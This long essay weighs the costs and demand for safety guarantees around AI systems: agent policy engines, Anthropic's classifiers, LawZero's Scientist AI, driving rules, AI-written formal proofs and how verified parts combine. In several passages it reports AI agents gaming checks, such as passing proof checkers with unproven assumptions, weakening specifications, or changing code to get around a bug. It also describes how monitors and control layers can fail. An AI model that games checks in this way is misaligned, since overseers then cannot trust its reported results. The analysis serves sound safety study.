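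Each check costs $0.000025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*. In the company's example, checking a purchasing agent that handles 100,000 sessions a month and uses five tools in each would cost $12.50 a month. Translating 20,000 tokens of English rules would add a one-time charge of $2.60. A web search by an agent on the same platform costs as much as 280 checks.

At that price, the check is worth buying even if the buyer thinks the danger is very unlikely. If an unauthorised purchase would cost the company $10,000, the fee is justified as long as the check prevents one such purchase in every 400 million actions. The larger expense is the staff time needed to write rules, keep them current and deal with legitimate purchases that they block.

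The delay also appears to be small. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) measured a research prototype of a policy layer, separate from Amazon's product. The layer added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy that took 2.28 milliseconds without it. A language model usually takes seconds to decide what to do next, so nobody would notice the difference. The prototype's decision records were more of a burden, because they kept accumulating in memory.

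Evidence of actual use is weaker. Amazon names PGA TOUR, Thomson Reuters, Workday and Swisscom among AgentCore's customers, but some may never have switched on Policy, which is only one part of the platform. In May 2026, two months after Policy went on general sale, AWS declared most of its programming components for AgentCore stable but left the one for Policy in alpha, an early stage of development. Companies that manage their systems through such components might reasonably have waited to adopt Policy.

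Since June 2026, the product's policies can also combine rules with learned filters that look for harmful content or sensitive information (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). This makes the product more useful, since few companies could write a logical rule that defines harmful content. But when a rule depends on a filter's result, the engine will correctly apply that result even if it is wrong. Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) advertised "real-time, deterministic controls", and a buyer might easily assume that decisions involving filters are just as certain.

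Amazon's automated reasoning checks have a similar limit. They apply to what a chatbot tells people, whereas Policy applies to what an agent does. A company supplies a document, such as its rules on parental leave, and software turns it into logical statements. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the answer into the same logic, and a solver checks whether it agrees with the rules. If leave requires 12 months of service and the employee has worked for eight, the solver can prove that "you qualify" is wrong. The proof covers only the solver's check, so it would not catch a mistake in translating the document or the answer. Someone who knows the leave policy still has to review its translation into logic.

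### What Anthropic pays for protection without proof

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how much overhead an AI company will accept for a safeguard that comes with no guarantee. They are additional models that screen conversations and block help with especially dangerous subjects, such as weapons that could kill many people. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

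Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in costs is large for a company that spends so much on computing. The extra refusals, about 3,800 per million harmless questions, also annoyed some users.

Anthropic's researchers then tried to make the system more efficient. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on real traffic, or 500 in a million. Much of the reduction in computation comes from probes, simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity as it runs and so add little computation. The paper reports that the new system uses one-fortieth as much computation as a more demanding classifier built for the same study. That classifier is different from the first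 version, so dividing 23.7 per cent by 40 would be a mistake. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

CaMeL and the classifiers guard against different things, so they can be compared only roughly, but CaMeL's overhead was much larger. It nearly tripled token use in the GPT-4o test, while the first classifiers increased computing by roughly a quarter. Even in its best benchmark result, CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed by 5.4 in 100, while the classifiers refused fewer than one harmless question in 200.

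Anthropic's experience partly supports the sceptical case, because its researchers treated an overhead of about a quarter as a problem to solve. It also shows that a company will accept that much overhead, at least for a while, when it fears a specific and very serious danger. It is much less clear whether a company would accept the same overhead to protect against common fraud.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

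Rules about tools work only for dangers that someone can describe in advance. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, wants a guardrail that can also assess unfamiliar actions. His non-profit LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own.

As a guardrail, it would work roughly as follows:

1. An ordinary agent proposes an action.
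2. Scientist AI considers the action and the agent's history, and estimates the probability that the action would cause harm.
3. If the probability is above a limit that people have set, the guardrail blocks the action.

This comes closer to the original idea of guaranteed-safe AI than a policy engine does, because the estimate depends on a model of the world. But the model is learned, so its estimate is a bound only if there is good reason to think the system doesn't underestimate harm.

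For a power grid, those estimates would have to be accurate for extremely small risks. A controller that acts once an hour takes 8,760 actions a year, so keeping the yearly risk of a blackout below one in a thousand requires an average risk per action of no more than about one in nine million. Showing from experience alone that the guardrail achieves this would take some 26 million actions without a blackout, the same 3,000 years of operation a regulator would need to see from an untested controller. The argument for trusting Scientist AI therefore has to come mostly from theory.

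In June 2026, LawZero researchers published a formal argument that a system trained in this way would have no hidden aims. LawZero concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. If this is right, the usual loss of performance might not arise. However, the claim concerns an idealised training method, and a buyer can't learn from it how often a working guardrail would block harmless actions or how much computing it would use.

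LawZero does not yet have a product whose cost or use could be measured. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that it had about 40 staff and was considering several possible uses for its work. It first aimed to build a tool that could be attached to other companies' models, and it hoped to work with firms such as the Canadian AI company Cohere. Its backers include the Gates Foundation, so for now it can continue without customers.

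Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero, told Patriquin that if other companies' models became so safe that his product was only 10 per cent better and "no one buys it", his colleagues would celebrate. That is reasonable for a charity that wants AI to be safe, but it assumes that customers would be right about those models. They might instead turn LawZero down because the models still failed in ways that no one noticed.

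Patriquin also quotes Andrew Forde, head of AI research at the consultancy KPMG Canada, who thinks a lack of trust is keeping companies from using AI more fully. This supports the view that guarantees could open new markets. But Forde adds that people are using these systems without trusting them. If so, distrust alone doesn't create the market a supplier of guarantees needs, which is one closed to AI without them.

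### Formal rules for driving

Carmakers have faced the same choice for longer, and the danger is more obvious. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules define a safe distance, who has priority and how a car must respond when a situation becomes dangerous. Any driving software, learned or not, can propose a manoeuvre, but the car carries it out only if the rules permit it.

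The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. ρ is the following car's reaction time, and a is its maximum possible acceleration during that time. b₁ is the following car's guaranteed minimum braking, and b₂ is the maximum possible braking of the car in front. If the result is negative, any distance is safe.

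Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the following car takes half a second to react, during which it could accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If the following car is sure to brake at 4 m/s² or more and the leading car could brake at up to 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 79 metres. A car that keeps this distance, and brakes as required when the gap closes to the minimum, cannot hit the car in front while those assumptions hold. The proof works step by step, like the one for the grid's checked layer.

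The assumptions also determine how much following distance the guarantee requires. If the following car is assumed to brake at 6 m/s² or more instead of 4, the minimum distance falls from 79 metres to about 39. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into a 79-metre gap, and the car would keep slowing down to restore it. A manufacturer can make the ride more pleasant by assuming stronger braking, and the proof will still be valid, but the car might not brake that hard on a wet road.

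RSS also guarantees less than it might seem to. A car that follows the rules should never cause an accident, but someone else can still drive into it. The rules also rely on sensor data, so they don't protect a pedestrian the car fails to detect.

### What carmakers ship

The chipmaker NVIDIA makes a driving system called DRIVE AV, which Mercedes-Benz uses in its CLA model. An end-to-end neural network drives the car, and conventional safety software runs alongside it. NVIDIA says this design makes cars "predictable, verifiable and resilient", and notes that the CLA won a top safety award from Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and rates their safety features.

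The stated reason is largely regulatory. According to a description of the system on SelfDrivingCars360, apparently taken from NVIDIA's own material, AI can match human driving but "regulators require more than performance". The safety layer uses fixed rules for functions such as emergency braking and collision warnings. NVIDIA plans the same approach for driverless cars, and its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes independent safety checks around Alpamayo, the company's AI driving model.

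This is good evidence that a large supplier will put rules around a learned system when it expects regulators to ask for them, but weaker evidence that buyers will pay extra for a guarantee. Emergency braking existed long before end-to-end AI, and EU law requires it on new cars, so manufacturers had to develop and pay for much of this layer anyway. Engineers can analyse fixed rules more easily than a neural network, but that doesn't prove the car will avoid collisions.

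Tesla instead relies on learned driving alone to choose the car's route through traffic, though the car still has ordinary emergency braking. In 2024 it released a version of its driver-assistance software in which, according to the company, one neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. Many customers bought the software without asking for a formal rule such as RSS.

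Both companies could rely on a human driver as the final safeguard. *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Software Debuts in All New Mercedes-Benz CLA*, from daily.dev, describes the system due to reach American customers by the end of 2026 as level 2, which means that the driver must supervise it at all times. The driver's role is like that of an engineer who approves each of the grid controller's actions, except that the driver is an unpaid customer. A supplier of guarantees has a much better chance of selling to robotaxi operators, who have no driver to take over and must answer for every accident.

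### The overhead that buyers accept

| Layer | What it guarantees | Measured cost | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Outside text cannot add steps to a plan | Nearly 3 times the tokens; 6 to 24 per cent of completed tasks lost with the two strongest models | Research; Chrome borrowed part of the design |
| FIDES | Rules on trusted and private data hold at each step | No comparable figure | Available in Microsoft's toolkit since May 2026 |
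| AgentCore Policy | Written rules apply to every intercepted action | $0.000025 per check, plus the work of writing rules | On general sale since March 2026 |
| Constitutional classifiers, first version | Nothing formal | 23.7 per cent more computing | Anthropic's own service |
| NVIDIA's safety stack | Fixed rules within defined limits | No comparable figure | Mercedes-Benz CLA |

Most guarantees on sale add so little overhead that customers would barely notice it. Similarly, users of Microsoft's verified message checkers would accept a slowdown of no more than 2 per cent. A company that is frightened enough will probably accept an overhead somewhere between that and the 23.7 per cent that Anthropic accepted. There is no good sign yet that businesses will pay double for tokens, or give up a tenth of their completed tasks, to get a proof.

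It is too early to conclude that they have refused. By October 2026, Policy had been on general sale for seven months and FIDES had been in Microsoft's toolkit for less than five, and a large company can easily spend that long deciding whether to use agents at all. The published evidence also comes largely from sellers and from researchers promoting their own defences, and an announcement that a feature is available doesn't show whether anyone has turned it on.

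Amazon and Microsoft could settle much of this with data they probably already have. The most useful figure would be the share of agents' actions that pass through an active policy, followed by the number of customers who keep the policy on after it has blocked a legitimate action. Independent researchers could survey the companies that left it off to learn whether they found it too much trouble or thought their agents were safe enough.

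## Whether AI-written proofs remove the cost

The cheapest guarantees on sale for AI agents are cheap because one proof serves every customer. AI might also lower the price by writing a new proof for each piece of software that needs one. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that this would take formal verification into the mainstream. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Language models are becoming good at writing proofs. A specialist still has to guide them, but he can imagine full automation within a few years.
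2. A proof checker rejects any wrong proof, so it does little harm if the model makes things up.
3. Proof becomes much cheaper, so much more software is worth verifying.
4. AI also writes a lot of code, and with a proof people could use that code without reading it.

If Kleppmann is right about AI-written proofs, one of the largest parts of the safety cost could almost disappear. ARIA acted on a similar expectation when it moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tools.

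### Why the prover can be untrustworthy

A formal proof is a series of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding a proof is hard because most possible steps lead nowhere, but a simple program can check each step, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, sum this up as "trust is free". But the checker confirms only that the proof supports the given statement, and an AI can pass without proving what it was asked to prove. Proof software lets people temporarily accept a statement without proof, which is useful in unfinished work, and add new assumptions. A stuck model could use either feature to pass the check. Kan and colleagues blocked both, and checked that the model hadn't altered or dropped any statement it was supposed to prove.

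These extra checks are easy to automate. What a program can't settle is whether the statement is the one that people needed.

### From single functions to an operating system

*DafnyBench* (2024) tested models on 782 programs in Dafny, the language Amazon used for its authorisation engine. The models had to supply hints that would let Dafny's automatic solver complete each proof. The solver completed 27 per cent of the proofs without hints and 68 per cent with hints from the best model. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best success rate at this kind of task had risen to 96 per cent.

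Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues set a harder task. Models had to write both a program and its proof from a formal specification, usually with five attempts allowed. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of it. The Lean collection also contained about 4,000 problems that the other two lacked, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. Most tasks asked for a single function, so the results are weak evidence about larger programs.

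By July 2026, models could prove much harder statements. Kan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. Proving a single lemma, or intermediate result, can take an expert hours or days. With up to 30 attempts at each lemma, the model proved all 4,257 in Iris's core, plus 217 about Rust's standard libraries.

However, people had already chosen and stated every lemma, which is a large part of the work. The human proofs had also been public for years, so the model may have learned from them. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* warns that it is hard to tell reasoning from recall in such tests. (Galois is a verification company, so it has an interest in the subject.)

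*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could organise the work themselves. The researchers built 43 software projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total, and gave agents 90 minutes to write the code and proofs for each project. GPT-5.5 met 87.3 per cent of the specifications but finished only 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. The unmet specifications often depended on a few shared facts about the whole program that the agent never discovered. For 14 per cent of the specifications GPT-5.5 failed to meet, the graders had rejected its solution as cheating.

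These figures probably understate what AI could do by October 2026, since 90 minutes is short and OpenAI has released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. But Ye and colleagues found a problem that better models may not fix. In five cases an agent made the proof easier partly by replacing an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specification.

### Verifying xv6

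The most impressive result on existing code comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The two MIT researchers used Claude agents to verify the core of xv6, a small teaching operating system. Its 6,657 lines of code can run on several processors at once and were not written with verification in mind.

The proof covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. One theorem states that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the machine can print only that or one of a few listed errors. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

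The xv6 proof took 102 days, including the time to build the method. If both researchers worked full-time throughout, that is about 15 minutes of expert labour per line of code, compared with half a day for seL4. The two proofs cover different properties, and the xv6 proof doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another or that the system will always keep making progress. But it covers far more of the hardware and more concurrent activity, so the saving in labour looks real and large.

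The AI subscriptions cost under $3,000, not counting rented computers. A company paying by the token would probably pay much more. The agents wrote 235 million tokens and read 174 billion, nearly all of them text that the provider had already processed and stored. Calculations by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, put GPT-6 Astra's public price at $50 per million output tokens. At that rate, the xv6 output would cost about $12,000. If the stored input cost 50 cents per million tokens, it would add about $86,000. The total would be around $15 per line of code, which is cheap for an operating system but may be too expensive for a restaurant's website.

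The researchers also contributed substantially, typing 6,058 prompts that contained about three times as much text as their paper. The agents were good at completing proofs but bad at inventing the abstractions that made the proofs manageable. Several times, an agent spent days producing lemmas without getting closer to the goal, until the researchers stopped it, worked out what they had misunderstood, and started again. The result therefore supports full automation less strongly than it supports Kleppmann's claim that proof is getting cheaper.

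### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented a proof that the equations describing fluid motion can break down in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then translated it into Lean and verified it in 17 hours.

John D. Cook, a mathematician and consultant, compares this with human labour in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. A 2005 source estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. Cook supposes that a research paper is 20 times harder, so the 166-page proof would take 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours. He concludes that AI has lowered the cost by four orders of magnitude.

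That conclusion is too strong. Cook divides hours of human labour by hours on the clock, and many agents may have worked during those 17 hours. The factor of 20 is also a guess. A fair comparison would need the price of the computing, but OpenAI reports token counts only for the search, not for the Lean translation. Its executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A reader commenting on Cook's post claims, without a source, that the translation alone used $1 million or $2 million of computing. If so, the cost would fall roughly tenfold, which would be a big improvement but wouldn't make proof almost free.

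Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Even so, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* left it to mathematicians to decide whether a breakdown under an applied force satisfies the official formulation of the problem. OpenAI says it does. Lean can't be used to settle this, because the question is whether the formal statement means the same as the official one.

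Most software is in a worse position than the Navier–Stokes problem, which had an official statement that experts had published in 2000. A company commissioning a program often has only a vague description of what it wants. Programs also change and need to run quickly, whereas a theorem stays the same once someone has proved it.

A further difficulty is that a proof about a physical system, such as a power grid, applies only to a model of that system. The fluid proof is about equations. OpenAI points out that a real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so the breakdown shows where the equations stop describing the fluid.

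### Specifications that people have to judge

Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. He says that writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. That is true, but it will matter less as people stop doing the latter. If proofs come to take almost no effort, specification could become most of the remaining work.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) explains why this cost is hard to remove. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. They might want to keep one 2 and get 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both 2s and get 1, 3, 4. An AI could prove that its program does either, but only the user knows which is right.

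Experts can miss such errors too. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Similarly, if a rule for a power grid controller said only that no instruction may overload a power line, a controller that never issued instructions would pass.

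AI can help find these mistakes. One method that Lahiri describes takes examples of correct behaviour, alters the outputs, and checks whether the specification rejects the altered versions. Another finds cases where AI-written programs give different answers and has the user pick the right one. In a small study with 15 professional developers, this method raised the share of AI-written code that they correctly judged from 40 to 84 per cent. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed several errors in their own benchmark. These methods reduce the number of questions that people have to answer but don't eliminate them.

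A project can quickly accumulate proofs without anyone knowing what they establish if people don't check the formal statements against the original claims. By July 2026, *EconCSLib* (2026) had used AI to translate 20 economics papers fully into Lean, and Lean had accepted the proofs. But people had done little of the work of checking that the formal statements matched the papers, a step *EconCSLib* describes as "expensive".

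The xv6 project had a similar problem. For a time, its theorem about surviving a power cut was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read it in full and found out only when they asked whether the work was finished. Earlier, agents had changed the specifications of individual functions to make the proofs easier.

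Kaashoek and Zeldovich limited this danger by focusing on the final theorem. If an agent weakens an intermediate specification too much, the final proof usually fails, so a person can review one statement instead of hundreds. But the theorem about the user's commands depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, about 70 per cent of the length of the operating system, and those definitions rely on more than 21,000 lines describing the processor.

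### World models and changes

Processors are far easier to describe than power grids, because people designed them and wrote down how they should behave. Even so, the official description of the processor contained a bug. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 discrepancies with their model of the computer. Many were harmless. In a more serious case, they had assumed that the disk would handle requests in order, but the emulator sometimes reordered them.

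AI may help engineers write a world model and look for gaps in it, but it can't supply measurements of events that nobody has observed. Engineers can restart a circuit board as often as they like to test a model of it, but they can't deliberately black out a country to test a model of its power grid.

The evidence on re-proving after a change is much more encouraging. The researchers updated the proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6. Among the 25 updates they could measure, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, partly because the new code also required a new specification. Repairing the proof after changes to the processor description took 0.8 to 10.9 hours. At Amazon, broken proofs had delayed updates to the authorisation engine by up to 14 days. If other projects got similar results, weekly product updates would no longer be a strong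 reason to avoid proof, as long as the specification stayed the same.

Combining proofs also still takes work. According to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, the field has dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of basics such as the C language, computer memory and concurrency, so a proof made with one set of tools often can't support a proof made with another. AI may reduce this work too. After finishing their proof in one system, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate all of it into Lean. The translation needed far less supervision than the original proof and was about half as long.

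### Why the relative price matters

The grid operator in the earlier example would pay up to £90,000 a year for a guarantee that costs £200,000. Suppose half of that cost comes from writing proofs. Even if AI wrote the proofs for free, the guarantee would still cost £100,000 and the operator would decline it. Free proofs would change the decision only if writing proofs made up at least 55 per cent of the cost.

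Cheaper modelling and specification could make up the difference. But the AI progress that lowers these costs could also make the ordinary controller safer, by improving it directly and by helping engineers test it and find its bugs. The guarantee would then prevent fewer blackouts and be worth less. In the table, the guaranteed controller always has a yearly blackout risk of 0.1 per cent, and the operator bears £10 million of the loss.

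| Effect of AI progress | Risk with the ordinary controller | Worth of the guarantee to the operator | Cost of the guarantee | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | £90,000 | £200,000 | Declines |
| Guarantees get cheaper | 1% | £90,000 | £60,000 | Adopts |
| Guarantees get cheaper and ordinary AI gets safer | 0.5% | £40,000 | £60,000 | Declines |
| Guarantees get much cheaper and ordinary AI gets safer | 0.5% | £40,000 | £30,000 | Adopts |

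In the third row, the guarantee costs less than a third of its original price, and the operator still doesn't want it, although society would gain £140,000 a year if the operator adopted it. With these starting figures, if the guarantee's benefit falls by some factor, its cost has to fall by more than 2.2 times that factor before the operator will want it. Kleppmann's forecast is about the cost of proof, so it could come true without leading to much adoption.

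There is some evidence that ordinary methods are improving too. In the tests of CaMeL, the newest models resisted nearly all of the fixed attacks without CaMeL's protection. Specifications that are easier to write also help people who don't want proofs. Lahiri reports that AI-written conditions on a program's output caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects, and a developer can check such conditions by running the program.

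But proof may still find mistakes that an AI misses when it reads the code. While working on one xv6 function, an agent failed to notice a bug that made the proof impossible, and worked around it by changing the code and adding an assumption. The researchers learned of the bug because the function could not be proved without those changes. A useful experiment would be to give a good AI bug-finder the original xv6 code and the same budget, and count how many of the 11 bugs it found. If it found ten in an afternoon, the case for paying for proof would look much weaker, at least for software like this.

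### When AI writes more code than people can review

The strongest reason to expect demand to rise is that AI produces code faster than people can review it. Lahiri adds that AI-written code usually looks right, which makes its mistakes harder to spot. Kleppmann would prefer a proof to human review, and expects that developers could eventually ignore AI-written code much as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces.

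In the adoption rule, time saved on review is part of b, the benefits other than a lower risk of failure. Suppose the operator spends £120,000 a year on engineers' reviews of AI-written changes to the controller, and a proof would halve the reviewing they need to do. The guarantee would then be worth an extra £60,000. This would raise its total value in the third row of the table to £100,000, and the operator would adopt it.

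The saving should grow as the code changes more often. Once engineers have agreed on what the controller must do, they can let AI rewrite its code many times and reread the specification only when the required behaviour changes. This seems to be the best economic argument for AI-written proofs, because it doesn't depend on the operator being afraid of blackouts.

This argument depends on someone already paying for careful review. Lahiri describes developers who accept AI-written code with little or no review. A proof would save them little or no work, and it would give them a specification to read. The argument therefore works best in areas where somebody insists on checking the code, such as aircraft software and cloud security. In consumer software, faster code production may lead to more unchecked code.

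### Evidence that would settle the question

The price of a proof should be fairly easy to measure. A buyer could ask several suppliers to quote for the same component with and without a machine-checked proof. Both versions would need to run equally fast, since an agent might otherwise choose a slow algorithm that is easy to verify. The quotes would also have to cover writing and reviewing the specification, and several years of upkeep.

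If the verified version still cost twice as much, Kleppmann's forecast would not yet have come true, and low adoption would be weak evidence of how buyers value safety. But the price of proof could hardly be the main obstacle if buyers still refused a verified version that cost only 5 per cent more.

The other useful figure is the share of new production code that companies ship with proofs. It should count lines of program code, not proof, because the xv6 agents wrote about 190 lines of proof for every line of the operating system. It should also record what each proof covers, because otherwise a company could attach a trivial theorem to everything it sells and appear to have fully adopted verification.

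This share might stay low for a while even if Kleppmann is right, because he expects culture to become the limiting factor once the technology works. His forecast is hard to refute because he gives no date beyond "the foreseeable future". A fairer test would start when the extra price of verified code becomes small and follow the share for perhaps three years. If companies quickly adopted AI testing in that time but still left out the proofs, a belief that testing was enough would be a more likely explanation than culture.

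## Whether small verified parts cover the dangers that matter

The main objection to relying on small verified parts is that their short specifications, which help them spread, leave out almost everything about the outside world. Researchers proposed guaranteed-safe AI because they feared that powerful AI systems could cause catastrophes, and flawless encryption in a browser does little to prevent those. If parts spread because so little has to be proved about them, the amount of verified software could rise for years while the risk from AI hardly changed.

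### Harm through permitted actions

Suppose the grid operator gives its engineers an AI assistant that reads equipment data and emails them advice but cannot send commands to the grid. The operator also installs three verified parts: encryption for the assistant's messages, a permission engine that checks every use of a tool, and a sandbox, built on a kernel like seL4, that confines the assistant's program.

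On a hot, still afternoon, the assistant emails an engineer to recommend raising the limit on a protective relay, the device that disconnects a line when the current gets too high. The email is well argued and cites real measurements, but the assistant doesn't account for how badly lines cool without wind. The engineer raises the limit, and the line overheats and fails. Its load moves to neighbouring lines, and a city loses power.

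All three proofs still hold. The email arrived unaltered, the rules allowed the assistant to write to engineers, and its program never left the sandbox.

| Verified part | What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The code computes what the standard prescribes and uses memory safely | Whether the message is true |
| Permission engine | Each request gets the answer that the written rules require | Whether the rules are right, and what a permitted email contains |
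| Sandbox | The kernel's code matches its specification, including the isolation of programs | What a program does through the channels it may use |

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) also acknowledges the usual technical gaps in his verified cryptography, such as unverified compilers and hand-written wrappers. Better engineering could close many of these gaps but wouldn't have prevented the blackout.

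None of the three proofs covers whether the advice is correct, whether the engineer trusts it too much, or whether a series of permitted steps adds up to something harmful. Nor do they show whether bad advice is an honest mistake or deliberate manipulation. A more capable assistant might have worked out which argument this particular engineer would accept.

The operator could forbid the assistant to email engineers, but that would make the assistant useless. A better solution is a verified check on the relay that rejects any limit above what the line can safely carry in the current weather. This check would have blocked the change no matter how thoroughly the assistant had convinced the engineer. But it needs a model of how power lines heat up, so it is more than a drop-in part with a one-line specification.

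Verification can therefore limit the damage from bad advice when the advice can only do harm through a machine that someone can model. Bad advice to a voter or an investor can usually do harm without such a machine.

### When guarantees combine

A system built from guaranteed parts is not automatically guaranteed as a whole. The standard way to combine the parts is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), funded by ARIA, develops this method mathematically.

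Suppose a car must start braking at least 30 metres before a stationary obstacle. A sensor guarantees a reading within 2 metres of the true distance, assuming clear air. A controller applies the brakes when the reading falls to 32 metres, which guarantees that braking starts in time, assuming the reading is accurate to within 2 metres.

When one part feeds another like this, the guarantees combine if three conditions hold:

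1. The assumption about the whole system implies the sensor's assumption. Here, the car drives only in clear air.
2. That assumption and the sensor's guarantee together imply the controller's assumption. The sensor is accurate to within 2 metres, which is what the controller needs.
3. The two guarantees together imply the guarantee that people want for the whole car, which is that it starts braking at least 30 metres from the obstacle.

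Now suppose the car enters fog, where the sensor reads 5 metres too high. The reading reaches 32 metres when the obstacle is 27 metres away, so the car brakes 3 metres too late. The controller's proof is still correct, but it relies on an assumption about the sensor that is false in fog.

Small risks also add up. If ten parts each have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking their guarantees, the chance that at least one does could be as high as about one in a hundred. To keep the yearly risk of a blackout below one in a thousand, the grid operator would need to keep each of the ten parts below one in ten thousand. Even then, the limit holds only if the parts' assumptions cover everything that could go wrong.

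### An unverified part inside a guaranteed system

As with the grid's checked layer, a whole system can have a guarantee even if one of its parts is an unverified AI model. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated emergency braking system. The system estimates the distance to the car in front by taking the median of three readings, from a radar, a laser and a learned camera system that has no guarantee. The median is never outside the range of the radar and laser readings, so if both are accurate, the estimate is accurate too, whatever the camera's reading.

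The radar's guarantee applies only if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's applies only if there is no rain or snow. Both conditions held in 35 per cent of the simulated situations. The researchers proved that the distance estimate would be accurate in those situations, and spent their testing time on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours, they could show that the car kept a safe distance with a probability of at least 94.59 per cent. Testing the whole system for the same time without the proof gave a lower bound of 91.55 per cent.

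This is a real gain, but the remaining 5.4 per cent would be far too high for a car on the road. Vin and colleagues also take the sensor makers' specifications and the brakes' strength as given, and leave the difference between the simulator and real roads to future work.

The design works because two trustworthy sensors can outvote the camera. The grid operator's assistant has no equivalent check. If an engineer has only the assistant's advice to go on, any guarantee about the engineer's decision has to assume that the advice is good, which nobody can currently prove for a large language model.

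### A false assumption in Wi-Fi

In Wi-Fi's WPA2 security standard, sound proofs about two parts did not guarantee that the whole was secure. One part is a handshake, in which a device and an access point agree on a secret key, and the other is an encryption method that uses the key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that the handshake produced a strong, secret key. Other proofs showed that the encryption was secure as long as it never used the same key and packet number twice.

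In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to make it do so. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes the attack:

1. The attacker blocks the device's reply to the third message of the handshake.
2. The access point, having received no reply, sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter to zero.
4. The device then reuses packet numbers with the same key, which can let the attacker decrypt its traffic.

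In assume-guarantee terms, the second condition failed. The handshake guaranteed a secret key, but the encryption also needed a counter that never reset to zero. Apparently nobody had examined the two parts together.

It is still possible to analyse how parts work together. Researchers later spent about 12 person-months modelling how the mechanisms interact, including how repeated packet numbers can leak keys. They found no attack on the keys that protect individual connections in the patched standard. Billions of devices benefit from that work, but a company that combines verified parts in an unusual way would have to pay for its own analysis.

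### What the critics object to

Full architectures add a world model, which is meant to cover what the small verified parts leave out. Some critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model.

Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that flaws in the lander's program wouldn't make it fail. The proof didn't cover the physical process of landing or a defective transistor. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

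Dickson is even more doubtful that proofs can cover the AI dangers that worry people most. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A proof that a chatbot never misinforms anyone would have to account for who might repeat its answers and in what context, since even a true statement can mislead. Dickson also asks how buyers could know that the machine they have is the one the proof describes.

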